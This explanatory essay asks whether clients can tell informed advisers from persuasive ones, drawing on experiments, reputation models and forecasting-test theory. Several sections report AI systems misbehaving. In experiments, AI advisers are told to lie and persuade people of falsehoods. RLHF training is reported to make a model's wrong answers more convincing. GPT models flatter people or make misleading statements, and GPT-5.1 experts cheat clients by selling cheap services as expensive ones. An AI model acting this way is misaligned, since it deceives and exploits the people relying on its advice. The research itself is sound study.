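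If he is right, seeming informed may take more work than Caminada supposed. A consultant has to answer questions and give convincing reasons, which is easier for someone who has studied the subject. Seeming informed would then take closer to as much work as being informed, so the consultant would save less work by not studying.

But vigilance can also work against informed advisers. According to the 2021 paper *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, vigilance leads people to reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs. That is sensible when most surprising claims are false, but it also favors an adviser who has found out what the trustees think over one whose research contradicts them.

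Mercier explains cases such as quack medicine as bugs in a system that otherwise works well. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are discriminating but is less convinced that this makes deception rare and unsuccessful. Both could be right about different kinds of claim. People soon catch someone who lies about where to find water, but they may never catch a quack whose patients would have recovered anyway.

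### When clients cannot check the advice

All these arguments work only if clients can recognise or punish bad advice. Four of their assumptions are hard to satisfy when nobody can check the advice in time.

**Clients observe outcomes.** Klein and Leffler assume that everyone knows about a cheat by the next period. If discovery takes T years, and the adviser can keep cheating until then, their condition becomes

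p ≥ k + (c − k)(1 + r)^T.

With the same costs and interest rate as before, the lowest price that keeps him honest is as follows.

| Years until clients find out | Lowest price that keeps the adviser honest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 48.3 |
| 10 | 58.9 |
| 20 | 89.6 |
| 40 | 221.2 |

At the original price of 100, the threat works if clients will find out within about 22 years. If discovery takes 40 years, trustees would have to pay more than five times the cost of informed advice for the threat to work. The 22-year limit suggests that reputation could discipline many advisers whose work takes years to judge. But the calculation assumes that clients will eventually find out and that the adviser will still be in business when they do.

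**Clients can identify advisers.** If customers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry shares the damage to its reputation, so each firm has less reason to be careful. Klein and Leffler also assume that firms cannot cheat and start again under a new name. A consulting firm may keep its name for decades, but the person who wrote a pension strategy might move to another firm long before anyone can judge the strategy.

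Repeat business may not keep an adviser honest if everyone knows when he will retire. Suppose he will retire after ten years. In the tenth year he has no future business to protect, so he will cheat, and clients will refuse to pay for informed advice. He then has nothing to protect in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler note that the problem is less severe when nobody knows the final date. Firms that outlive their employees may also avoid it, although their employees will still have a final year.

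**Clients can combine what rival advisers tell them.** Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that clients hear everything, understand it without effort and cannot be distracted by large numbers of useless messages. Under those conditions, one adviser who knew about an error could correct it for everybody. Trustees who hire a single consultant hear only one side. If they hire two who disagree, they have to decide who is right on a question they hired consultants to answer.

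## Can clients tell an informed adviser from a persuasive one?

Trustees whose consultants disagree have little to go on except how well each one argues and how confident he sounds. To find out how people cope in this position, researchers have run experiments in which they control how accurate the advisers are. The questions, such as how much someone in a photograph weighs, have known answers, so the researchers can tell some clients whether the advice was right and not tell others.

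### Selling confidence

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had people sell their judgments to other participants. The advisers claimed more confidence than their accuracy justified, and this helped them sell. They were overconfident even when each had a customer to himself, but competition with other sellers made them more overconfident. Competition still raised their confidence in the third experiment, where some advisers were better than others.

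Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes an experiment by Moore that closely resembles the first of these. Before paying, buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights he had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, so advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

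Price and Stone (2004) explain such choices by a *confidence heuristic*, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. This is reasonable where confident people usually do know more, but an uninformed adviser can claim to be 95% sure as easily as an informed one.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that advisers may deliberately overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit. These advisers may be misjudging their clients. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that Gaertig and Simmons found people rated advice with a probability or a range at least as highly as advice that sounded certain, and that most people choosing between two advisers preferred the one who included the uncertainty. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) similarly found that reflective people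 saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was very certain.

An informed consultant who admits that forty-year forecasts are uncertain won't necessarily lose the trustees. But an uninformed consultant can admit the same thing, and a made-up probability of 70% sounds the same as one based on a month of analysis.

### When clients can check

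Confidence can also backfire. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked people to estimate weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then named a ten-pound range and said how sure he was. Confident advisers said they were 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones 30%. Within each group, some advisers were right about five photographs in a row and the others were wrong about all five.

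The researchers measured an adviser's influence by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's. Someone who guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 165 had moved 75% of the way. In the second of two experiments, with 377 people, some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser's estimate had been. They moved 82% of the way towards accurate advisers and 53% towards inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far they moved. They also gave their lowest credibility ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong.

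People who never learned the answers moved 93% of the way towards the advice of confident advisers and 60% of the way towards that of hesitant ones. The advisers' accuracy made no difference. These participants rated the confident advisers only slightly more credible, so their ratings were more cautious than their actions.

A third group could buy feedback with a ticket in a $100 prize draw. Those with a hesitant adviser bought it for about 32% of the photographs, and those with a confident adviser for about 13%. Confidence both increased an adviser's influence and made people less likely to check.

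In the opening example of the two consultants, the uninformed one earned more if his chance of being found out was below 24%. If clients there checked as often as these participants did, and every check exposed him, he would expect to earn 448 if he sounded hesitant and 828 if he sounded confident, compared with 600 for the informed consultant. A lottery ticket is a poor stand-in for the cost of auditing a consultant, but the example shows how an uninformed consultant could earn more than an informed one by sounding confident.

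Sah and colleagues deliberately made both accurate and inaccurate advisers sound confident. Outside the laboratory, confident advisers are often somewhat more likely to be right, so relying on confidence will mislead people less than it did in the study, except in markets where uninformed advisers have learned to sound confident.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Clients can usually judge some of what an adviser tells them. In *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (2013), Agnew, Bateman and colleagues studied how clients use the advice they can judge to form an opinion of the rest. Their 1,274 Australian participants watched videos of two actors playing financial advisers, who gave opposite advice on four topics. Participants chose whose advice to follow on each topic. Only one adviser was right each time, though not necessarily the same one.

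Participants found it easier to pick the right advice on paying off a credit card and merging several retirement accounts into one than on diversifying a share portfolio and choosing an index fund with low fees. They chose the right advice 83% of the time overall and more than 90% of the time on credit card debt. In the first round, they were 22 percentage points less likely to choose well on diversification than on debt, and 34 points less likely on fund fees.

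They also favoured younger advisers and those labelled "Certified Financial Planner". In an earlier test, people often could not tell real certifications from fake ones.

Some participants already knew the right answers, so the 83% overstates how much they learned from the advisers. Before the videos, 138 people gave the wrong answer about merging accounts. After hearing both sides, 103 of them chose the right advice, but 95 people who had started with the right answer chose the wrong advice.

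Afterwards, participants rated the advisers. Some had seen an adviser who began with good advice on an easy topic, gave bad advice on both hard topics and finished with good advice on the other easy one. They tended to find him as trustworthy and competent as an adviser who was always right. An adviser with the opposite pattern was also right twice, but participants trusted him less than any other adviser except those who were always wrong.

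Agnew and colleagues explain this with a model by Roland Fryer and others, in which people interpret unclear evidence to fit what they already believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good adviser is right 80% of the time and a poor one 40%. A client starts out undecided about which kind she has. Each answer she thinks is right doubles her odds that he is good, and each answer she thinks is wrong divides them by three. She can't judge the hard topics, so she assumes he is right about them if she already thinks well of him and wrong if she doesn't.

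| Topic | Her belief that he is good, if he is right only on easy topics | If he is right only on hard topics |
|---|---|---|
| First (easy) | 67% | 25% |
| Second (hard) | 80% | 10% |
| Third (hard) | 89% | 4% |
| Fourth (easy) | 94% | 1% |

She would end at 31% for both advisers if she could judge all four answers, but at 80% for one and 10% for the other if she ignored the hard topics. Most of the gap therefore arises because she cannot judge the hard topics, and reading her own opinion into them widens it.

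This helps an uninformed consultant. The easy topics take little effort to learn, and Caminada's consultant has already learned them by finding out what his clients know so that he can avoid contradicting it. The trustees then extend their good opinion of him to the forty-year strategy.

Agnew and colleagues also cite a review in which Australia's financial regulator graded the retirement advice given to a small sample of clients. The regulator graded 3% of the advice good, 58% adequate and the rest poor, while 86% of the clients rated the quality of their advice highly. The grades partly reflected whether advisers had followed required procedures, so some clients may have been right to like advice that the regulator marked down.

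### AI advisers with a track record

Actors in a video can't answer questions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, let people exchange messages with an AI adviser that could defend its answers. In each of their four experiments, participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, with two options for each. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. (It goes down.)

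Participants then discussed five of the questions with the AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. The first four conversations gave it a track record. Depending on the experiment, it argued for the right answer in all of them, half of them or none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

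The first two experiments involved 251 students. The final conversation was about a question they had been very unsure about, and the table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer.

| | Adviser right 100% of the time before | Right 50% | Right 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participants did not | 90% | 88% | 89% |

When participants got no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had never been wrong. Even participants who saw all four errors followed its advice more often than not, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

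The third experiment was a harder test for the adviser. All 420 participants had answered the last question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the adviser was always arguing for a false answer. Some participants talked to the AI, and others saw only a one-line message naming an answer.

| | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
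| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer bad advisers. But there is also no sign that people could detect a bad adviser without feedback.

Everyone who followed the adviser in that last round gave up a correct answer. Feedback protected people whose adviser had always been wrong, but it made people with a reliable adviser easier to mislead. When the reliable adviser made its first error, 67% of those who had received feedback followed its advice, compared with 38% of those who had never seen its record. An adviser can therefore build a good reputation on questions that clients can check and then use it when they have no way to check the answer.

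In the fourth experiment, participants followed the AI in 83% of first-round disagreements, before it had any track record. Across the experiments, trust tended to start high and fall when people saw mistakes. This makes it harder for an informed adviser to stand out by being right, because clients may already trust his rivals nearly as much.

### When the truth is easier to argue

Even without feedback, people had some ability to tell true claims from false ones. In the early rounds of the second experiment, which used questions they felt sure about, the always-right adviser won 83% of disagreements and the always-wrong one 53%. But the participants who had heard only false claims were just as ready to believe the adviser in the last round. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to reject a claim but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

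Across all four experiments combined, the advantage of arguing for the truth depended on how confident participants were in their own answer at the start. The advantage was about 1 percentage point when they were 50% confident and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. Almost all of this gap arose because participants who were right became much harder to talk out of their answer when they were confident.

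The advantage appeared in conversations but not with one-line messages. Talking may give a client who knows something about the subject the chance to find a flaw. In one question, participants had to say when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days was half its final size. An AI that had to argue for day five instead of the correct answer, day nine, gave up in 54% of conversations.

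These results fit Mercier's view that people weigh arguments sensibly, but mainly for people who already know the answer and so least need advice. Feeling sure is not a reliable guide either, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, although people who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

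### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either an AI or another participant, and everyone who received advice saw the correct answers. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The table gives the results for the last conversation.

| | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right before | 90% | 51% |
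| Right half the time before | 55% | 45% |
| Arguing for a true answer | 78% | 65% |
| Arguing for a false answer | 63% | 33% |

A perfect record did little to help human advisers. Jones and colleagues suspect that many could not explain even the right answers convincingly. When human advisers argued for a true answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), compared with 5% for the AI.

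Clients seem to reward explanations as well as results, which is partly good for informed advisers. But the AI also persuaded 63% of people to accept a falsehood, so a good explanation is weak evidence that the adviser is right.

Human advisers were least convincing when they argued for a false answer after choosing the true one themselves, succeeding 26% of the time. Those who argued for a false answer they had chosen succeeded 43% of the time, not significantly less than the 56% for advisers who argued for a true answer they had chosen. Clients were better at resisting advisers who knew they were wrong than advisers who didn't, which helps consultants who sincerely believe claims they haven't checked.

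### Lying and not knowing

The AI advisers in these experiments were lying when they argued for false answers, and could have answered correctly if the researchers had let them. A consultant who has done no research, by contrast, doesn't know which answer is right, and would guess correctly about half the time on a question with two options.

The adviser that was right 50% of the time is therefore the closest match for him. Without feedback, it did almost as well as the one that was always right, 88% against 90%. With feedback, it fell behind by 15 points in the first experiment and 35 in the fourth. So feedback can hurt a guesser too, even though his errors are less obvious than those of an adviser who is always wrong. But this AI also had the information to tell when it was arguing for a falsehood, and none of the experiments included an AI that lacked that information.

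An AI can also learn to give convincing wrong answers without being told to mislead, because people who can't tell whether an answer is right can reward only how right it looks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human approval made a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people checking them.

Later work has found AI systems to be very persuasive, but offers less evidence on whether training on approval is the cause. Jones and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Liu and others in which AI systems were better than human participants at convincing people of both true and false statements. Their own experiments used two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%. But when arguing for falsehoods, GPT-5 made misleading statements more often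 (84% versus 66%) and never explicitly conceded. Jones and colleagues think this may just be because GPT-5 followed its instructions better.

### Suspected bias and suspected error

Clients who doubt an adviser may suspect that he is biased or that he doesn't know enough. Haran and Shalvi (2020), in *The implicit honesty premium*, ran five experiments on how much each suspicion matters. People used advice less when they suspected deliberate bias than when they suspected an honest error, such as one due to a lack of knowledge. The difference remained even when they were told how accurate the advice was.

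In *Better be wrong than do wrong*, a 2020 talk, Haran and Shalvi reported that participants gave more weight to advice from honest but incompetent advisers than to advice from competent but dishonest ones. Participants did not seem to be aware of this preference. They rated both kinds of adviser equally highly and showed no preference for honesty when choosing one.

The effect helps any adviser who seems to have no conflict of interest, whatever he knows. A pension consultant on a fixed fee can truthfully say that he gains nothing by recommending shares over bonds. If the trustees doubt him, they will probably doubt his knowledge, which reduces his influence less than doubts about his motives would. An informed adviser on commission faces the more damaging doubts about his motives.

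Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pension fund is $100 million short, but its trustees think the gap is $60 million. An informed consultant who earns a commission exaggerates the gap as $110 million. The trustees suspect him, so they move only 40% of the way towards his figure and settle on $80 million. An uninformed consultant who is paid a fee is equally likely to say $50 million or $150 million. The trustees trust his motives, so they move 60% of the way, to either $54 million or $114 million. Their estimate is off by $20 million with the first consultant and by an average of $30 million with the second.

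There is a good reason to be harder on bias than on honest mistakes. When a client asks ten advisers, their honest mistakes should partly cancel out, but if all ten earn commissions on the same product, averaging their advice won't remove the bias. The argument is weaker for trustees who hire only one consultant, and when uninformed consultants all repeat the same consensus and so make the same mistakes.

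Institutional Investor concluded from the research that financial advisers must be "seen as being honest" as well as be honest. It recommended giving clients undivided attention and answering them promptly, though it said sound advice comes first. An uninformed adviser can also be attentive and prompt.

Clients may also misjudge whether an adviser is mistaken or lying. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants watched the AI argue for four wrong answers, then rated how likely it was that the errors were accidental and how likely it was that someone had told the AI to mislead them. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated accident 5.7 and deception 5.9. If clients can't tell the two apart, they will give some liars the benefit of the doubt they mean to give for honest mistakes.

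## Does reputation punish advice that cannot be proved wrong?

A consultant who tells trustees that a fund gained 8% last year, when it lost money, risks embarrassment when someone reads the accounts. If he says that the fund has excellent long-term prospects, without believing it, no accounts will ever show that he lied. This is a *deniable lie*, a false statement that the outcome can never prove to have been a lie. An adviser who cares about his reputation has an obvious reason not to lie about last year's returns, but much less reason to be honest about the fund's prospects.

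### Lies with different risks

Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, set up a laboratory market in which people could choose how risky a lie to tell. Half of the 162 participants were managers and half were investors. In each round, a manager looked at three cards, each with a 50% chance of showing a star, and reported a number of stars to an investor, who decided whether to invest 100 tokens. The computer then turned over one of the three cards for both to see. Investors who invested ended up with 300 tokens if the card showed a star and 30 if it was blank. The manager earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 if not, whatever the card showed.

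A blank card shows that a manager's claim of three stars was false, but it can't disprove a claim of two stars, because a manager with two stars also has a blank card.

Some managers met a new, randomly chosen investor in each of the 27 rounds. The others kept the same investor throughout and could build a reputation. The table covers managers who lied at least once and shows how often they told each lie when they had the chance.

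| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | New investor each round | Same investor throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims three stars, has none | 100% | 28% | 1% |
| Claims three stars, has one | 67% | 31% | 3% |
| Claims three stars, has two | 33% | 42% | 17% |
| Deniable lie (for example, claims two stars, has one) | 0% | 52% | 47% |

Reputation nearly eliminated the riskiest lies, but the small drop in deniable lies could be due to chance. Investors with a permanent manager invested 16% of the time in the round after they caught him lying. After a blank card that exposed no lie, they invested 63% of the time, so they were punishing the lie rather than the loss.

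Among managers with a permanent investor who lied at least once, 47% told only deniable lies and always reported three stars truthfully. They earned an average of 203 tokens, compared with 172 for the others. Only 9% of liars who met new investors each round followed this strategy, and they earned no more than the others.

With reputation at stake, managers in Tergiman and Villeval's study on average replaced detectable lies mostly with the truth, although the paper concludes that people replaced them with deniable lies. When managers had one star, false claims of three fell from 26% to 3%, while truthful reports rose from 28% to 50%. False claims of two, which were deniable, hardly changed (44% and 46%).

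Investors could have caught even the careful liars by counting the blank cards that followed two-star claims. When an honest manager claims two stars, the card is blank a third of the time. For a manager who claims two stars whenever he has two or fewer, it is blank 57% of the time. Over 27 rounds, he would have about 13 or 14 blank cards after two-star claims, compared with about eight for an honest manager who made the same number of claims. Investors became warier of two-star claims as the game went on, but Tergiman and Villeval found no clear sign that investors trusted a particular manager less after many of his two-star claims were followed by blank cards.

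The managers in this experiment always knew what was on their cards, so they were lying rather than bullshitting. But a manager who claimed two stars every time without looking would have been just as safe from exposure.

### Cheating that half the clients never notice

An adviser can also escape punishment because bad service happens to suit some of his clients. Dulleck and colleagues studied this with 936 students, using the costs and problems that Erlei later used in the equal-margins example. Half of the clients had a big problem, which the cheap service could not solve, and sellers always knew which ones.

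The experiment had 16 versions, which combined four conditions in every possible way:

- **Liability:** the seller has to solve the client's problem.
- **Verifiability:** the seller has to charge for the service he actually provided.
- **Reputation:** clients can recognise sellers they have dealt with before.
- **Competition:** clients choose among four sellers and can compare their prices.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade buyers and sellers achieved between them.

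| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability or verifiability | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Verifiability had almost no effect by itself, although theory predicts it will work as well as liability. That prediction assumes sellers choose equal margins, which they did only about 4% of the time. Competition lowered prices by about two units and brought in more clients, but it did not reliably make sellers more honest.

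The results for reputation were mixed. When sellers faced neither liability nor verifiability, reputation raised the share of clients who traded from 45% to 63%. It also reduced how often sellers provided the cheap service but charged for the expensive one, from 88% to 62%. But sellers were about as likely to leave a big problem unsolved with reputation (56%) as without it (53%). Their average earnings rose from 2.69 to 3.21 a round, while clients earned 0.75, less than the 1.60 they could have had by not trading. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that being able to recognise a seller may have made clients too trusting.

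A seller who always provides the cheap service solves half of his clients' problems. Those clients have no reason to complain, and many will come back. Reputation had a large effect in similar experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, where every client needed the better service and so always noticed when they did not get it. Dulleck and colleagues think that undetected cheating may explain why reputation had so little effect in their own market. Their clients also knew only their own history with each seller, not other clients' experiences.

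A pension consultant who recommends the same mix of shares and bonds to everyone is in a similar position to the seller of cheap repairs. The mix will suit some funds, and their trustees may recommend him to others. A court would struggle to hold him liable, because it would first have to establish that the mix was wrong for the fund. Dulleck and colleagues point out that even in medicine a court may be unable to tell whether a treatment worked, for example when the patient complained of pain.

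### The same market with AI agents

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran this market with AI agents. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, played four experts and four clients, who traded for 16 rounds. Some experts had no set goal. Others were instructed to maximise their own earnings, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the combined earnings of expert and client.

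The next table shows how often clients with a big problem got only the cheap service when there was neither liability nor verifiability. The human figures come from the versions of Dulleck and colleagues' experiment in which experts competed, because the AI clients could also choose among experts.

| Experts | Clients cannot recognise them | Clients can recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% |
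| AI, no set goal | 100% | 87% |
| AI, own earnings | 100% | 100% |
| AI, fairness | 2% | 5% |
| AI, combined earnings | 6% | 3% |

The experts' instructions mattered far more than reputation. Human sellers fell between the extremes, partly because some were honest in every round and others never were.

Erlei and Meub report that reputation raised clients' total earnings from $103 to $184 when experts had no set goal, but lowered them from $160 to $55 when experts cared only about their own earnings. Chance could explain much of this. The selfish experts gave almost everyone the cheap service, whether or not clients could recognise them. Average prices and earnings imply that this service solved about 69% of problems without reputation and 48% with it, so the clients who could recognise experts seem to have had more big problems. For experts with no set goal, the implied rates are 63% without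 reputation and 77% with it, again almost entirely from cheap services. The safer conclusion is that reputation did little to make selfish experts honest, and that its effect on clients' earnings remains unclear.

The AI clients also behaved differently from human ones. They concentrated on the cheapest expert, so experts who had any clients served about three per round, compared with 1.5 in the human market. They paid less, about 4.6 instead of 5.4 to 5.8 when experts had no set goal. Once prices were low enough, they kept buying even from experts who had repeatedly failed them, and they did not consider what the prices implied about an expert's incentives. The experiment used only one model, and other models may be better at learning to punish bad experts.

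### Passing a forecasting test without knowing anything

Attaching a probability to a claim makes it harder to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she can say that she gave a 30% chance of no rain. But clients can still check her forecasts over many days. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days when she says 70%, and likewise for her other probabilities.

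Calibration is a low standard. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, and so is one who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. Only the second forecaster's predictions would help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

A person who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain has at least learned that it rains half the time. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without knowing even that. She can do this whatever the weather by choosing some of her forecasts at random.

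A set of lecture slides by Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a version with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. To pass this rough test, the forecaster needs rain on no more than about half of the days when she says 25%, and on at least about half of the days when she says 75%. We can describe her method with two running scores:

- **e** is the number of rainy days minus the number of dry days, among the days when she said 25%.
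- **d** is the number of dry days minus the number of rainy days, among the days when she said 75%.

A positive score means that she is failing on that forecast. If d is zero or below, she says 75%. Otherwise, if e is zero or below, she says 25%. If both are positive, she says 25% with probability

d / (d + e),

and 75% the rest of the time. She therefore tends to avoid whichever forecast has served her worse.

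Suppose e is 2 and d is 4. She says 25% with probability 2/3. Tracking e² + d², which is now 4 + 16 = 20, shows why the method works.

| | She says 25% (probability 2/3) | She says 75% (probability 1/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 3² + 4² = 25 | 2² + 3² = 13 | 21 |
| It stays dry | 1² + 4² = 17 | 2² + 5² = 29 | 21 |

The total rises by 1 on average whether or not it rains. If we count negative scores as zero, it never rises by more than 1 a day on average under her rule. After 10,000 days, it therefore averages at most 10,000, so neither score is likely to be much above 100. An excess of 100 days is only 1% of 10,000, and that share keeps shrinking as the number of days grows.

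The guarantee holds for every possible pattern of weather only because she chooses at random. If her forecasts followed a fixed rule, it could stay dry whenever she said 75% and rain whenever she said 25%.

The method also works for finer forecasts, and tougher tests do not solve the problem. A client might check separately whether a forecaster is calibrated on Mondays, or on days after rain. According to *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, a consultant who knows in advance which calibration tests he will face can pass them all, even if there are infinitely many.

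Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003, which Foster and Vohra explain in their survey *Calibration* (2011). It covers any test that ends after a finite number of days and gives a forecaster who knows the true odds at least a 95% chance of passing. A forecaster who knows nothing can randomise her forecasts so that she has about the same chance of passing, whatever happens.

Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests that can take forever to pass a forecaster, as long as any failure comes within a finite time. Their result covers every such test that rarely fails a true expert and uses only the forecasts people made, not those they would have made had the weather been different.

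The proofs use a game in which an opponent, Nature, chooses the odds of rain to make the forecaster fail. If she knew Nature's odds, she could report them and would probably pass, because the test rarely fails people who know the truth. The minimax theorem, a basic result about such games, then implies that she has a random strategy that does just as well without knowing the odds.

### Assumptions that restore a useful test

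These results are about guarantees for the worst case, and a client may not need one. *An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) illustrates this with a one-day test. A forecaster passes if she puts the chance of rain at 50% or more and it rains, or below 50% and it stays dry. When the true chance is exactly 50%, a real expert passes half the time, and so does a fake who picks her forecast at random. But suppose the true chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The expert then passes 75% of the time on average, while the fake still passes 50%. Over 100 such days, their records would look very different.

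A client who knows something about how the world works can learn from a forecaster's record. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues that assumes a forecaster eventually learns enough from the data to predict long-run frequencies. She must name a date by which she will have learned enough, and after that date her predictions must be precise. But some assumptions help only in principle. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) considers one under which an infinite record can separate informed experts from uninformed ones but no finite record can.

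Comparing two forecasters can also work if one of them is informed. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein based on the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable each forecaster said the actual outcomes were. Suppose Ann gives 90% to one outcome each day, while Ben always says 50%. The ratio in Ann's favour is multiplied by 1.8 (0.9/0.5) each day her favoured outcome occurs and by 0.2 (0.1/0.5) each day it does not. If she is right on nine of the first ten days, the ratio reaches about 40 to 1. If one forecaster knows the true odds, the test either identifies that forecaster or shows that the two sets of forecasts were nearly the same.

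Comparing two forecasters doesn't work if neither is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that uninformed forecasters can each produce false forecasts that pass the test, without coordinating. Hiring a second consultant therefore gives trustees no more protection if neither consultant has done the work.

Clients with unlimited patience have another option. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) gives a test that no random strategy is sure to pass. Pomatto illustrates such tests with swans. The forecaster submits a theory that gives the probability of every possible sequence of black and white swans. The tester then picks a number n so large that, under the forecaster's theory, seeing n white swans and then a black one is very unlikely. The forecaster fails if that happens. An expert who knows the true odds will seldom fail, but an ignorant forecaster cannot choose a theory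 that is safe against every sequence. Foster and Vohra note that exposing one can take an extremely long time.

Limits on computing power can also help. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, and no efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer is known. Bluffing successfully can therefore take much more computation than running the test.

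All of this is much more useful for weather forecasting than for pension advice. The trustees could build a record by asking a consultant for yearly forecasts, but he might predict single years well and still know little about the next four decades.

Silva also shows how a fake expert can keep a reputation forever, even among rational clients who see her whole record. Each client tells her something he knows, and she uses it to advise the next one. If her advice becomes as accurate as a real expert's would be, clients cannot tell the difference from her record. Silva's inspiration was the oracle at Delphi, whose priests heard news from important visitors. A pension consultant with many clients could do the same by learning from one fund's staff what to tell another's trustees. His advice might then be good, but he would owe that to his reputation for expertise, which brought him the clients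 he learned from.

### When honest advice looks dishonest

Reputation can also make an honest adviser's advice worse. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which it can destroy all the value of his advice. As Hu and Lei summarise the setting, good experts want what their clients want, while bad experts always recommend the serious treatment. A good expert who recommends that treatment because the client needs it looks more like a bad one. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) classes this as pandering.

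Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of broken-down cars need a new engine and the rest need only an adjustment. Dishonest mechanics always recommend a new engine. Drivers can see what a mechanic recommended in the past but not whether he was right, and they avoid him if they think there is more than a 15% chance that he is dishonest.

Drivers currently put that chance at 10% for a certain honest mechanic. If he recommends an engine, it rises to

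0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 18%,

and he loses all his future customers. If he recommends an adjustment, it falls to zero. A mechanic who cares enough about future business will recommend the adjustment even to a driver who needs an engine.

Drivers also know that the mechanic's advice is worthless when his reputation is at stake, so they stay away. By the formula above, that happens whenever their suspicion is over about 8%, since one engine recommendation would then push it past 15%. But if drivers stay away at 8%, a mechanic they suspect at 5% has the same problem, because one engine recommendation would raise their suspicion to 9.5%. The limit drops to about 4%, then to 2%, and so on, until drivers avoid any mechanic they suspect at all, even though almost all mechanics are honest.

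The collapse depends on drivers being unable to check whether the car needed an engine, and on each driver caring only about today's repair. Ely and Välimäki show that clients and experts can avoid the loss if both have long-run goals. A taxi company, for example, might accept some engine recommendations to find out whether a mechanic is honest, because it will need him again.

A pension consultant could face a milder version of the problem. Suppose his research shows that a pension fund needs an expensive product that dishonest consultants recommend to everyone. He may suggest a cheap index fund instead to protect his reputation. If he would recommend the index fund whatever he found, the trustees gain nothing from his research, and he might as well save the cost of doing it.

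### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating is like a probability forecast. The top rating means a borrower is very unlikely to default, so one default does not prove the agency was careless or dishonest. The company that issues a security usually pays for its rating, which gives agencies a reason to be generous. The agencies' defenders reply that if an agency became known for generous ratings, investors would ignore them, and issuers would then stop paying for them.

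Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet examined the defence that reputation keeps rating agencies honest in *Rating the Raters* (2009). In their model, reputation does so only if enough of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If those ratings become a major source of income, the agency sometimes rates too leniently, and it always does so once its reputation is good enough.

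A simplified example shows that a rating agency has more to gain from inflating ratings when complex products bring in a larger share of its income. Suppose an honest agency earns 100 a year, which makes its future business worth 1,000 at an interest rate of 10%. Inflating its ratings for a year would double what it earns from complex products, but would also create a 4% risk that a wave of defaults puts it out of business, an expected loss of 40. If complex products normally bring in 20 a year, the agency would gain only 20 by inflating their ratings, so it stays strict. If they bring in 60, it would gain 60, and the threat to its reputation is no longer enough to deter it.

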